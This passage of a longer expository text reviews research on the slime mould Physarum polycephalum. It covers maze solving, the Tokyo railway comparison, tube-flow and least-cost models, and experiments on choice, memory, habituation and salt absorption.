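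Food or moisture makes the nearby part of the cell contract more often and soften, so sol flows towards it. Light and some salts stiffen the cell locally and keep sol away. Each patch also pulls on its neighbours, which tends to bring them into the same rhythm, so a change at one end of the cell spreads to the other as a wave of contraction. Reid also describes evidence for a chemical signal, probably calcium or the energy carrier ATP, which travels with the sol and strengthens contractions wherever it arrives.

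### The maze and the Tokyo map

Nakagaki's group let a plasmodium fill every corridor of a maze before placing food at the entrance and the exit, rather than starting it at the entrance to look for the exit. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Nakagaki worked, describes this procedure in its press release *粘菌が迷路を最短ルートで解く能力があることを世界で初めて発見* (2000). The plasmodium drew back from the dead ends and kept tubes in all the corridors that joined the two pieces of food. Then it gave up the longer tubes until one thick tube remained on the shortest route. Most of its body ended up on the food, where it could feed, and the tube kept the two halves together as one organism.

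The corridors forked and rejoined in two places, making four possible routes. In the version of the maze that Nakagaki and two mathematicians later modelled, the longer branch exceeded the shorter by 7% at one fork and by less than 5% at the other, so the plasmodium's final shape reflected fairly small differences in length. RIKEN overstated the task's difficulty by classing it with hard mathematical problems such as planning a salesman's round of visits, which becomes rapidly harder with each added town. A computer can quickly find the shortest route between two points even in a very large network.

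The organism does not always succeed. Reid and the biologist Madeleine Beekman tested it on a maze with more than 32,000 routes, based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It sometimes built the shortest possible network, but often a longer one. When they then changed the shape of the maze, many plasmodia withdrew completely, flowed through it again and did better than the first time. Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues also note in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network* (2008) that the real slime mould can go wrong where a maze contains a "double-edge", two separate paths between the same two points.

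Nakagaki's laboratory later gave the organism a task with many destinations. Tero et al. (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, put 36 pieces of food on a plate about 17 centimetres wide, in the positions of cities around Tokyo, and a small plasmodium at Tokyo itself. The plasmodium spread over most of the land area, then thinned out, and after 26 hours a network of tubes connected the food. In some runs the researchers shone bright light on the sea, the lakes and the high ground. Plasmodia avoid light, so the organism faced roughly the same obstacles as the engineers who built Tokyo's railways.

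The researchers compared the tubes with the real railway on three measures. The baseline for the first two was the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the cities. This tree has no loops, so trips between neighbouring cities can be roundabout and any break cuts the network in two.

| Measure | Tokyo railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (minimum spanning tree = 1) | 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
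| Average distance between cities (minimum spanning tree = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Chance that one random break cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14 ± 4% with light, 20 ± 13% without |

The slime mould's networks were about as short and as direct as the railway, but they broke apart more easily. They also varied considerably between runs, and none exactly matched the railway map. Planners built the railway up over time without a single design, and it is not known to be the best possible network. The comparison therefore shows that the organism's compromise between length and directness falls within the range engineers accept, but not that it is the best possible. A computer model by the same group, which used a simple rule for each tube, had a higher ratio of robustness to length, at about 0.7 compared with about 0.5 for both the railway and the slime mould.

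### The rule for a single tube

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, had worked out that rule for the maze. They represent the plasmodium as a set of tubes that meet at junctions. The flow through one tube is

Q = (D/L)(p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its ends, L is its length and D is its conductance, a measure of how easily sol passes through. Conductance depends on the fourth power of the tube's radius, so a tube twice as wide has sixteen times the conductance. At every junction, as much sol flows out as flows in. The two places with food are the exceptions. A fixed amount of sol enters the network at one of them and leaves at the other.

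These equations also describe water in rigid pipes. What makes the network adapt is a second rule, for how the conductance changes:

dD/dt = f(|Q|) − rD

The first term makes a tube widen with the flow it carries, whichever way the flow runs. The second makes the tube shrink at a rate r, so a tube without flow disappears. A dead end has no flow because sol that went in would have nowhere to go. In every simulation the dead ends vanished first, as they do in the organism.

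Among other simplifications, the model leaves out the way real flow reverses with each contraction, though Tero and colleagues found essentially the same results when they made the modelled flow go back and forth. The evidence that flow widens tubes was qualitative when they wrote. They could only suggest that drag from fast-flowing sol on the tube walls might line up the fibres in the gel, much as stretching a plastic sheet lines up its molecules.

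### A ring with two arms

The group also tested a simpler case than the maze. They formed a plasmodium into a ring with food at two points. The two arms connecting the food were 13 mm and 42 mm long, and the longer one disappeared.

The model gives the same result, which can be worked out by hand. Suppose the total flow and the decay rate r are both 1, a tube widens in direct proportion to its flow (f = |Q|), and both arms start with a conductance of 0.5. The pressure difference between the two pieces of food is the same for both arms, so each arm's flow is proportional to its conductance divided by its length, which is 0.5/13 = 0.0385 for the short arm and 0.5/42 = 0.0119 for the long one. The short arm therefore carries 0.0385/0.0504, or about 76%, of the flow, and the long arm the other 24%.

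The short arm's conductance changes at a rate of 0.76 − 0.5 = +0.26, and the long arm's at 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.26. One unit of time is how long an unused tube takes to lose about 63% of its conductance. After a tenth of a unit, the conductances are about 0.53 and 0.47, and the short arm's share of the flow has risen to 78%, which makes its conductance grow further.

| Time | Conductance of short arm | Conductance of long arm | Share of flow in short arm |
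|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | over 99% |

The pressure difference p explains why only the short arm survives. An arm with conductance D and length L carries a flow of Dp/L, so its conductance changes at the rate D(p/L − 1). In these units, an arm grows if p is greater than its length and shrinks if p is less. At the start p is about 19.9, so the short arm, of length 13, grows and the long arm, of length 42, shrinks. As the short arm widens, p falls to 13 and the short arm stops growing. The long arm keeps shrinking because it could survive only if p were 42.

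The arms' starting widths don't affect which one survives. If the long arm starts with a conductance of 0.9 and the short arm with 0.1, the short arm still carries 26% of the flow, which is more than enough to maintain it, so it grows. Miyaji and Ohnishi proved that this version of the model finds the shortest path on any planar network, meaning one that can lie flat without tubes crossing.

However, this result depends on the form of the growth rule. Tero and colleagues let a tube widen in proportion to |Q|^μ and varied μ. If μ is less than 1, a weak flow is enough to keep a narrow tube open, and both arms survive. If μ is greater than 1, strong flows gain an extra advantage, and the outcome depends on the starting conductances. With μ = 2, the long arm in the example would replace the short one if its initial conductance were more than about ten times as large. Tero and colleagues therefore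 described a trade-off in which the network settles quickly when μ is large, and slowly but always on the shorter arm when μ = 1. They preferred a more realistic S-shaped rule, in which growth levels off because tubes have a maximum width. With this rule, several routes survive when the total flow is large. That agrees with an earlier observation that a plasmodium keeps more tubes when it has less food to cover, which leaves more of its body for connections.

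Reid describes an experiment by Mori and Koaze in which plasmodia connected two pieces of food by the shorter route around a circular arena, whatever the arena's size. Reid concludes that the organism responds to the ratio of the two routes' lengths, and likens this to Weber's law, the finding that people and other animals judge differences in proportion to the size of what they compare. In the tube model, the flow divides according to this ratio, so doubling both arms of the ring leaves the 76% unchanged. The physics of flow is therefore enough to produce the resemblance to human judgement, without any part of the cell comparing the lengths.

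### The cheapest network

The tube model describes how the network changes but does not say whether the organism gains anything from the final shape. The physicist Ricard Solé and a colleague took up this question in terms of energy. Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, add up two costs. Pushing sol through a tube uses energy because of friction, and a wide tube reduces this cost. Maintaining a tube also uses energy, and a wide tube increases that one. For the ring, with total flow I, the sum is

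F = I²/(D₁/L₁ + D₂/L₂) + c(D₁L₁ + D₂L₂)

where the first term is the friction, the second is the upkeep, and c sets the price of upkeep relative to friction.

For one tube carrying a flow Q, with c set to 1, friction adds LQ²/D to the cost and upkeep adds LD. The total is lowest, at 2LQ, when D equals Q. The minimum cost per unit of flow is therefore twice the tube's length, so the lowest-cost arrangement sends all the flow through the shorter arm. In the example, the cost is then 26, against 84 for the long arm alone. The ring starts at a cost of 47.4, with both arms half open. Under the tube model, the cost falls to 37.3 after one unit of time, 28.9 after three and 26.4 after six. Solé and Pla-Mauri apply the same approach to branching networks, where only the branches that lead to food survive, and to a square grid.

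If the two arms are equally long, any split of the flow has the same cost, provided that the width of each arm matches its share. Öz (2026), in *Slime Mold 'Intelligence' Might Just Be Physics After All*, a news report on the version of the study in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, points out that experimenters could use this case as a test by varying the arms' starting widths and checking whether these predict the final split. The test could not distinguish the least-cost account from the older tube model, because Tero and colleagues had already derived the same result for μ = 1, but it would be worth doing because it would show which growth rule the organism follows. With μ greater than 1, the arm that began wider would take all the flow, and with μ less than 1, the flow would end up equally divided.

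The phrase "least action" in the title overstates the mathematical result. In physics, a principle of least action derives a system's whole motion from a single quantity. Solé and Pla-Mauri acknowledge that their principle covers only the flow at each moment, for tubes of given widths. The slow change in the widths, which removes the long arm, follows from a separate assumption that the network always moves towards lower cost.

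The formula for the energy needed to maintain a tube is also an assumption. Solé and Pla-Mauri suggest two, one proportional to D and one to D², and use the first for the ring. Under the second, a single wide tube needs so much energy that keeping a narrow one open beside it uses less in total, and in the example the long arm would permanently keep about 3% of the flow. To find out whether a plasmodium really minimizes its energy use, a biologist would have to measure how much energy it takes to maintain a tube.

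Proverbio and Giordano (2026) give a related proof in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, but they model the network as an electrical circuit. Each segment lets almost nothing through until the pressure across it exceeds a threshold, and then opens, which represents gel breaking down into sol under pressure. They prove that the flow eventually concentrates on the path with the lowest sum of thresholds, which is the shortest path if the threshold is proportional to length. When the threshold is less sharp, side branches remain, as they often do in real plasmodia. With no threshold, the flow spreads through the whole maze.

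Proverbio and Giordano conclude that a linear response cannot solve a maze, whereas Tero and colleagues found that the linear rule is the one that reliably does. They use "linear" to mean different things. Proverbio and Giordano's linear tube has a fixed width, and in the ring it would permanently leave 24% of the flow in the long arm. The linear tube of the older model changes its width, and the ring shows that it survives only if the pressure across it reaches its length. This condition acts as a threshold, although nobody built one into the model. Once settled, both models send the flow the same way and minimize the sum of length times flow, but the network reaches that state differently in each. Proverbio and Giordano acknowledge that the parameters of their circuit do not correspond to quantities that could be measured in the cell.

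An experiment with light supports the general idea that each length of tube is a burden to the organism. Nakagaki and colleagues, whose work Reid describes, made a plasmodium connect two pieces of food across the border between a dark area and a lit one. The tube bent at the border so that more of its length lay in the dark, much as a ray of light bends on entering glass, and it bent more in brighter light. When the whole area was lit, the path was the same as in complete darkness. This is what one would expect if light increases the burden of each millimetre of tube, since an equal increase everywhere would leave the straight line the least burdensome path.

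### Paths without an organism

Solé and Pla-Mauri conclude that finding a short path cannot by itself be evidence of cognition, because several non-living systems that have not evolved cognition also do it. Water seeps through sand or porous rock along the paths of least resistance. The front of a spreading chemical reaction reaches the exit of a maze by the shortest route. Droplets can follow a chemical gradient to its source, and marbles on a tilted surface roll into low-energy arrangements that resemble efficient networks.

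In an early summary, *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada noted that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture through which waves travel, may be able to navigate a maze, and they modelled the plasmodium with equations of a similar type. RIKEN's press release presented the maze result both as proof that a single cell has a high capacity for processing information and as a consequence of the physical properties of the cell's material. The maze researchers also wrote an essay for Times Higher Education on whether slime mould is intelligent, and began their answer by supposing that biological phenomena are physical ones.

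Some of these comparisons work better than others. Water in fixed channels divides among all the routes rather than taking only the shortest, as the sol does at first in the ring. A stream that deepens its bed where it flows fastest would be a closer match, because its past flow changes its future path. A chemical wave passes through every corridor and arrives first by the shortest one, so an observer has to time the wave to find that path. The plasmodium keeps the short path as part of its body and uses it to share food. Still, the examples show that simple local rules can pick out a short path without an overall plan.

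Solé and Pla-Mauri add that the experimenters set the problem by building the walls, letting the plasmodium fill the corridors and deciding where to put the food. The network then has only one cheapest shape to settle into. They conclude that the apparent intelligence appears "within an artificial setting" and is not a faculty of the organism. They also describe two branches of an exploring plasmodium that met and fused into a closed loop, after which the whole network withdrew. In the model, a loop with no source and no outlet has no flow, so all its tubes decay, which can look like a considered response to a place without food.

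The point about the artificial setting is weaker than the point about water and marbles. Psychologists also build the mazes they test rats in, and nobody concludes from this that rats do not learn. But a rat runs the same maze many times while the psychologist looks for improvement, whereas slime mould researchers, as Reid notes, have not framed their maze tests in terms of learning. Reid still thinks the behaviour deserves to be called navigation. The plasmodium first spreads out and finds several pieces of food, which Reid compares to building a map, and then improves the route between them, as route-planning programs do. That description fits a plasmodium in the wild better than a plasmodium in the maze experiment, where the experimenters had already spread it through the corridors.

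Tero and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Solé and Pla-Mauri with much the same equations. They wrote that the dynamics of the tubes "can be regarded as a means of information processing" without a nervous system, because each part of the cell follows its own rule and no central unit is necessary. Proverbio and Giordano likewise say that memory and problem solving can emerge from local responses in a network. So the equations alone don't settle whether the slime mould processes information. An exact equation also describes how *E. coli* adapts, and Mattingly and colleagues still measured the information that the cell obtains.

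The tubes fit the working definition of information processing. Under the linear rule, a tube's conductance is a running average of the flow it has carried, weighted towards recent flow. This trace of past flow affects where the sol goes next. But a stream bed that deepens with use also fits the definition, which is the old worry that the concept of information processing is too broad. A defender of slime mould cognition therefore needs evidence beyond the shortest path, such as a response that changes with experience in a way that flow and friction do not explain.

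### Before there is a network

All these models start with a connected network. They assume that the plasmodium has already explored the maze and that its contractions at the food will drive sol between the two food sites. They leave out how it finds food, as well as its learning and its choices between foods, for which other researchers have separate evidence. Solving the maze also depends on receptors that respond to food, which the models represent by labelling two points as source and sink.

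Some of the exploration has a simple explanation too. Andrew Adamatzky, a computer scientist, put food at the centre of a circular maze whose walls cut through the agar jelly on which the plasmodium crawls. Chemicals from the food could spread only along the corridors, so a plasmodium at the outside followed the shortest path just by moving towards higher concentrations. Reid finds this unsurprising. Other mazes, whose walls are thin plastic sheets on top of the jelly, are harder because the chemicals pass underneath the walls and the plasmodium sometimes has to turn away from the strongest signal to reach the food.

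Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*, studied how a plasmodium settles on a direction without food. They starved small plasmodia and placed each one in a dark patch surrounded by blue light, which plasmodia avoid strongly but can cross if it is dim enough. The patches came in five shapes, including a hexagon, a star and a zigzag diamond, with areas of 10 to 30 square millimetres. They photographed the plasmodia every two minutes for 24 hours, and in some runs took pictures every few seconds to record the contractions.

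Each of the 32 plasmodia first filled its patch with a dense network and then pushed small protrusions into the light all round the edge. Most of these stayed below about a tenth of the size of the network in the dark and soon withdrew. The few that grew large enough to cross the light left the patch close to the ends of its longest axis. Long axes usually end in corners, so the group checked whether corners alone could explain this preference. It remained in nearly circular patches and in the zigzag diamond, whose corners are similarly sharp but lie at the ends of axes of different lengths. *PRX Life* published the study in 2026 (Cockerill, 2026, *Physicists Discover How Slime Mold 'Makes Decisions' Without a Brain*).

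Schick and colleagues followed one plasmodium in a hexagon in detail. For about an hour and a half, the main wave of contraction kept changing direction, and protrusions appeared on several sides. One extended more than a millimetre into the light before shrinking back. About 20 minutes before the escape, the wave settled in one direction, about 10 degrees from the one in which the plasmodium left. They also broke the contractions down into a few basic patterns. Several of these alternated during the exploration, and a different one dominated at the end.

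They then asked which direction of flow would be most efficient. In a simulated network of tubes that filled the trap, they looked for the contractions that used the most energy to move sol along and the least to slosh it back and forth. For the hexagon, the best direction was at first about 90 degrees, where the failed protrusion had been. The real network had a large hole on one side, though, and when the group added it to the simulation, the best axis shifted to 120 degrees and the second best was at 30. They interpreted the two axes together as pointing to the observed escape at 160 degrees. But that is about 40 degrees from the first axis and 50 from the second, and the group made the correction after the escape, for a single organism. The tendency to leave along the longest axis is well supported, but there is weaker evidence that this direction is the most efficient for transport.

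The light traps only partly support the idea that a plasmodium settles into its most efficient shape. The trapped plasmodium spent most of its time in less efficient states. It tried several patterns of flow and settled on one only when it left, and Schick and colleagues suggest that without such harsh confinement a plasmodium might never need to settle on the best one. A theory of the final shape therefore misses most of what the organism does. However, the shape of the plasmodium's body does seem to have determined the direction in which it left. There was no food outside the trap, and the long axis gave no information about what lay beyond the light.

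Schick and colleagues call the outcome a decision that emerges from the cell's internal flows instead of from central computation. A variant of the experiment could show whether those flows also respond to conditions outside the cell. If a weak food source lay beyond one of the trap's long sides, the trap's shape and the chemical signal would favour different exits. If the plasmodium still always left along the long axis, it would be following its own mechanics. If it switched to the side above a certain food concentration, it would be combining the signal with those mechanics, and that concentration would measure their relative weight.

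## How slime mould chooses, remembers and learns

Flow and friction can explain how a plasmodium finds the shortest path, but researchers have also looked for effects of its past in food choice, several kinds of memory, and habituation, and have often found them. They disagree about what carries the record of that past. In several experiments, the best candidate is a substance that the cell has absorbed or left behind.

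### Choosing between two arms

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, tested plasmodia on the two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces two machines with unknown payouts and must decide how long to try both before settling on one. The gambler may settle on the worse machine after exploring too little, or waste money on it by exploring too much. Researchers had already tested pigeons, sticklebacks, bumblebees and humans on versions of this problem.

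For the plasmodium, each arm was a 31-millimetre row of jelly blocks, each a millimetre wide and either blank or containing oats. The group put 25 milligrams of plasmodium between the two rows, kept it in the dark and photographed it every ten minutes for up to 48 hours. The first block on each side contained oats so that the cell would start on both. The group counted an arm as chosen if the cell reached the far end of that arm first.

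When the arms were equally good, the cells on average explored both equally. With four food blocks on one arm and eight on the other, they explored about seven blocks on each arm and then advanced quickly along only the richer one. When the food blocks were in random positions, the cells explored about eleven blocks before committing to one arm. They still usually chose the richer arm, even though the poorer one often had more food in its first few blocks. They also usually chose the richer arm when both had eight food blocks but one arm's blocks contained twice as much oats in total.

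Reid and colleagues then compared ten rules that a cell might follow at each step. The simplest was to keep going in the same direction. The most demanding was the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for the standard version of the problem, which also counts the future value of exploring. The rule that best fitted the recorded movements was of middling complexity:

P(right) = A_R / (A_R + A_L)

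Here A_R and A_L are one plus the number of food blocks found so far on the right and on the left, so the odds start even. A cell that has found three food blocks on the right and one on the left goes right with a probability of 4/6, or 67%. Four more finds on the right would raise this to 80%. In simulations this rule did nearly as well as the best strategy.

The group also included a rule for simple attraction, in which the cell moves towards whichever neighbouring block contains food. It fitted poorly, which is good evidence that the food already found affects where the cell goes. But the cell may not need a memory for this. The piece of plasmodium was large enough to cover both arms, so it could still have been lying on the food it had found earlier. More past finds on one side would then mean that more of the body was touching food there, and food makes the nearby part of the cell soften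 and draw in sol. Reid and colleagues similarly say that local reinforcement could carry out the rule without any central calculation. Removing the food blocks behind the advancing front would show whether the preference lasts after contact with the food ends.

The rule also reinforces itself, because each find on the right leads to more moves to the right and so to more finds there. If both arms consisted entirely of food, the rule would send some cells mostly left and others mostly right, while the average over many cells stayed even. Reid and colleagues plotted averages for the equal arms, so individual cells may have favoured one side more than the plots show.

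Pigeons and sticklebacks improved at the task over repeated tests, but each plasmodium faced it only once, so its strategy was not learned in the psychologist's sense. Reid and colleagues therefore credit it to evolution rather than to the experience of individual cells.

### Food against light, and a decoy

Reid's later review also describes a choice experiment in which the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered plasmodia rich food under strong light, which is dangerous to them, and poorer food in the dark. The plasmodia chose the dark unless the lit food was at least five times as concentrated. Mechanics could produce this apparent weighing of risk against reward. Food softens the cell and light stiffens it, so one would expect the effect of the food to outweigh that of the light above some concentration.

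A second experiment by Latty and Beekman is harder to explain in this way. They offered plasmodia two options that differed in food and light, balanced so that the plasmodia preferred neither. When they added a third, worse option, the plasmodia began to favour one of the original two. Economists would call this irrational, because adding a worse option should not change how the other two compare. Advertisers exploit the same effect in people, and psychologists call the worse option a decoy.

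The rule from the two-armed bandit, in which the cell divides its choices in proportion to value, cannot produce a decoy effect. If two foods are worth 10 each, each gets 50% of the choices. Adding a third food worth 5 changes the shares to 40%, 40% and 20%, so the original two remain equal. To produce the effect, the decoy must change how the cell responds to at least one of the other foods. The three feeding sites might compete for the same limited supply of sol, but testing this would require recording the contractions at all three.

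In another experiment, the same pair put plasmodia inside a grid of food discs and measured how long each one stayed before moving away. The discs stood on plastic circles, so the cell could not detect the next disc through the jelly. Plasmodia stayed longer if they had recently met high-quality food, and longer in the dark than in the light. The effect of recent food could come from better nourishment rather than memory, so it is weaker evidence of memory than it first appears.

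Choices also depend on what the cell lacks. The biologist Audrey Dussutour and her colleagues offered plasmodia eleven foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate, none of them ideal. The plasmodia spread over several foods at once, in a combination close to the ideal, so the cell's response to each food probably depends on what the rest of the body is taking in.

Ray and colleagues tried to follow a decision as it happened. They stretched a single tube of plasmodium between two pieces of food and recorded how strongly and how often it contracted at 50 points along its length. From these recordings they calculated transfer entropy, the measure of directed information flow that physicists had applied to *E. coli*. When the two foods were identical, information passed from the ends of the tube to the middle. When one was better, it passed from the region near the rejected food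 to the region near the chosen one. A fivefold difference in food quality went with about four times as much transfer.

Reid takes this last result as some evidence that the transfer helps to cause the decision. But a larger difference in food could separately increase the transfer and make the choice clearer. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish a cause, or even show whether contractions in one region strengthen or weaken those in another. Blocking the tube halfway and seeing whether the cell still chose the better food would be a more direct test.

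### Memory in slime, tubes and rhythms

Reid defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, and notes that computers have it too. The slime mould has at least three forms of memory in this broad sense, each with its own mechanism.

A crawling plasmodium leaves a layer of transparent slime behind it and generally avoids ground that slime already covers. Reid and three colleagues tested whether this helps it find its way by putting a U-shaped barrier between a plasmodium and a source of sugar. The sugar draws the cell into the U, and to get out it has to move away from the strongest signal. On clean jelly, the slime marks the inside of the trap as visited and so drives the cell out. On jelly already coated with slime, the cell's own trail does not stand out, and plasmodia reached the sugar much less efficiently. Without a trap, the cells did not need the trail, so the coating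 does not seem simply to have slowed them down.

Avoiding its own slime does not always help a plasmodium. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues repeated the comparison in three kinds of maze. The trail improved navigation in open mazes with scattered obstacles and in corridors with two decision points, but not in a maze with three decision points and several long dead ends. A plasmodium that entered a dead end there could not quickly go back, because its own slime was in the way. The slime marks only where the cell has been, whereas a rat that remembered the maze's layout would know it could leave a dead end the way it came in.

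The response to slime varies with circumstances, however. Plasmodia cross their own trails if the signal from food is strong enough. They avoid ground where starved or stressed plasmodia of the same strain have been, but are attracted to ground where well-fed ones have been. They also tend to avoid the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, unless the only alternative carries the slime of their own strain. Reid suggests that the other species' ground is more likely to have food left because its tastes are slightly different.

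The philosophers Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein argue that the trail is memory outside the body. They draw on the idea of extended cognition, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers made famous in 1998 with the example of a forgetful man who uses a notebook as his memory. The plasmodium's trail records where it has been, and the plasmodium uses that record to navigate. Opponents of this view would presumably call the same record memory if it were inside the cell. Sims and Kiverstein also describe the trail as cognitive niche construction, in which an organism builds structures around itself that help it solve problems.

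The coated dishes support the claim that the cell relies on its trail, but they don't show that the trail is part of its cognition. A plasmodium also relies on moist ground to crawl, and nobody counts the moisture as part of its cognition. Defenders can reply that moisture carries no record of the cell's past. A harder problem is that the cell never recalls where it has been. It turns away from slime only when it touches it, much as it turns away from salt. This fits Lyon's broad sense of memory but not the narrow one, which requires information detached from the stimulus. Other plasmodia also respond to the trail, so it doesn't belong to one cell in particular, though other people can likewise read a person's notebook.

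Slime mould keeps a record inside its body, in the widths of its tubes. Mirna Kramar and Karen Alim found that tubes near a piece of food grow thicker, while those far from it or running in other directions shrink. This happens because food triggers the local release of the chemical signal that travels with the sol. The signal softens the tubes it reaches, and wider tubes carry more of it. The pattern remains as a trace of where the food was, and when the cell meets new food in the same direction, the wide tubes can already carry sol towards it. Reid suggests that we could call the thickening memorizing and the shrinking of other tubes forgetting. Physics explains the record completely enough that these words add little. But unlike a stream bed, the tubes are shaped by a chemical signal from food as well as by the force of the flow.

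Saigusa and colleagues found that plasmodia can anticipate regularly timed changes in their surroundings. Plasmodia slow down in cold, dry air, and the group exposed them to short spells of it at regular intervals, for example every hour. After three spells, the plasmodia slowed when a fourth was due, although the air stayed warm and moist. When no more spells came, they went back to moving steadily. As much as six hours later, a single spell was enough to bring back the anticipatory slowing.

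In *E. coli*, anticipation depended on a link between two sugars that natural selection had built into the lineage. Here the experimenters chose the interval, and the plasmodium picked it up within hours. Lingering cold cannot explain a slowdown that comes when the next cold spell is due, after normal movement has resumed. A control is to give other plasmodia the same number of cold spells at irregular times. If they also slowed an hour after the last spell, the regularity would not matter.

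The mechanism may be the cell's own rhythms, though Reid calls this untested. Rats seem to time long intervals with an internal oscillator, and a plasmodium has many oscillating parts. Hourly spells might bring the rhythms with an hourly period into step. These would drift apart once the spells stopped, and a later spell would restart them together. But one spell should restart rhythms of every length, so this account does not yet explain why the hourly ones dominate hours later.

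### Habituation to bitter bridges

The best-known experiment on learning in slime mould, reported in *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016), tested habituation. Each day a plasmodium had to crawl over a 13-millimetre bridge of jelly to reach new food. The bridge was plain for 200 plasmodia, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Plasmodia avoid both of these bitter substances, but the researchers chose doses weak enough for the cells to cross without harm.

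On the first day, plasmodia on plain jelly took about an hour to move onto the bridge and another hour to cross it, spreading out broadly. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and took four hours to cross, in a thin strand that touched as little of the bridge as possible. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. Over five days both groups hesitated less and spread more widely, and the quinine group doubled its crossing speed. By the sixth day the shape and size of their advancing fronts matched those of plasmodia on plain jelly, though the quinine group was still somewhat slower and the caffeine group still hesitated longer.

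On the sixth day, the group also ran the main control, giving caffeine to some plasmodia used to quinine and quinine to some used to caffeine. These cells avoided the new repellent as strongly as cells that had never encountered either one. This rules out fatigue, and also hunger, which might have made the cells less cautious in general after days of delayed meals. Half of the control plasmodia encountered a repellent for the first time that day and avoided it, so age and handling do not explain the change either.

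After two days on plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as strongly as on the first day. The caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine had only partly returned. This recovery is weak evidence of learning.

Swapping the repellents does not rule out sensory adaptation, one of the standard alternatives to habituation. A cell might have become less sensitive to quinine while sensing caffeine as well as ever. Boisseau and colleagues say that the failure to generalize from one repellent to the other points to a change in the "primary sensors" and not at a central level. They still count this as habituation, but their interpretation weakens the claim if the definition of habituation excludes reduced sensitivity. However, sensory adaptation usually fades in much less than a day, which counts against it as an explanation. Dishabituation would be a better test, but the bridge experiment could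 not test for it, because the cells that met the other repellent then spent two days on plain jelly before they met any repellent again.

### Salt as the memory

Vogel and Dussutour's *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms* (2016) reported that habituation can pass from one piece of plasmodium to another. Pieces of the same strain fuse when they touch. According to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, Dussutour's team cut plasmodia into more than 4,000 pieces, habituated half of them to salt, and fused the pieces in various combinations. A fused cell ignored the salt if even one of its pieces was habituated. A photograph in *Blob can learn and teach*, a press release from the French national research centre CNRS, shows the part that had never been exposed to salt leading the way over the bridge.

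Naive pieces ignored salt only after three hours of contact with a habituated piece, according to Space Daily's *The blob can learn and teach*, a reprint of the centre's release. By then a tube had formed where the pieces met. Vogel and Dussutour described the naive plasmodia as acquiring a learned behaviour from the habituated ones. Reid objects that the plasmodia mix their contents when they fuse and become one cell. On this view, the experiment shows that the trace of the training moves with the cell's fluid, which helps explain the mechanism but is not teaching.

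Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, looked for that trace and concluded that it was the salt itself. They cut 20 large plasmodia in half and, for six days, fed one half of each on ordinary oat jelly and the other on salted oat jelly. Samples from the salt-fed halves then crossed a bridge twice as salty as their food about as readily as a plain one, while samples from the other halves strongly avoided the salty bridge. The salt-fed halves contained about ten times as much sodium as the others, and the more sodium a plasmodium had, the less it avoided salt. Most of the sodium left the cells during three days on ordinary food.

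The group then let plasmodia dry out into sclerotia, a dormant form that can survive for years, and revived them with water after a month. Within a day, 94 of 100 trained cells crossed a salt bridge, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. Nearly all the cells, trained or not, crossed plain bridges. The trained cells had kept part of their extra sodium through dormancy, even when they had dried on salt-free paper.

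Boussard and colleagues call the absorbed salt a "circulating memory". They propose that external salt slows the cell by disturbing the voltage across its membrane, and that sodium inside may restore the balance. This would explain most of the results. The response weakens as the salt accumulates and returns as it leaves, and fusion spreads the salt through the tubes. If quinine and caffeine also accumulate, which Boussard and colleagues consider possible, a cell loaded with quinine would still avoid caffeine, so the control that ruled out fatigue does not rule out absorption.

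It is doubtful that a cell full of salt has learned anything about salt. It may be more like a person whose body has adjusted to the thin air at high altitude. The salt-fed plasmodia were also exposed to salt continuously, whereas the standard procedure for habituation uses separate trials. An unpublished side result also suggests a bodily change. When Boussard and colleagues revived cells after a year of dormancy, 224 of 267 untrained cells died, but only about half of the trained ones did. If the salt had made the trained cells hardier, they had gained more than the ability to ignore a harmless nuisance.

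On the other hand, every memory has some physical basis. *E. coli* stores its memory in methyl groups that the cell itself attaches, whereas the slime mould's supposed memory trace is the stimulus itself, salt absorbed into the cell. Absorbed salt meets the definition of information processing, but so does the water in a sponge, because it affects how much more the sponge will soak up.

Absorbed salt may not fully explain habituation. Boussard and colleagues placed drops of salt water on untrained plasmodia and waited two hours for the cells to absorb them. In a salty arena, these cells spread faster than cells that had absorbed plain water but were just as slow to put out a first protrusion, so forced absorption reproduced only part of the effect of training. The group also allows that the repellent may not be the only information that supports habituation.

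Repeated contact with salt can also have the opposite effect. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, whose study Reid describes, found that plasmodia repeatedly exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it, which is called sensitization. They suggest that these cells had accumulated more salt than those in the earlier work. Salt buildup could then explain both results if a moderate amount made further salt tolerable and a larger amount made it dangerous. An experimenter could test this by measuring sodium and avoidance over a wide range of doses. If the explanation is right, avoidance should first fall and then rise, whereas Boussard and colleagues saw only the fall. The disagreement makes it hard to say how a wild slime mould would respond to its second encounter with salt.

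### The tube network and a model of recovery

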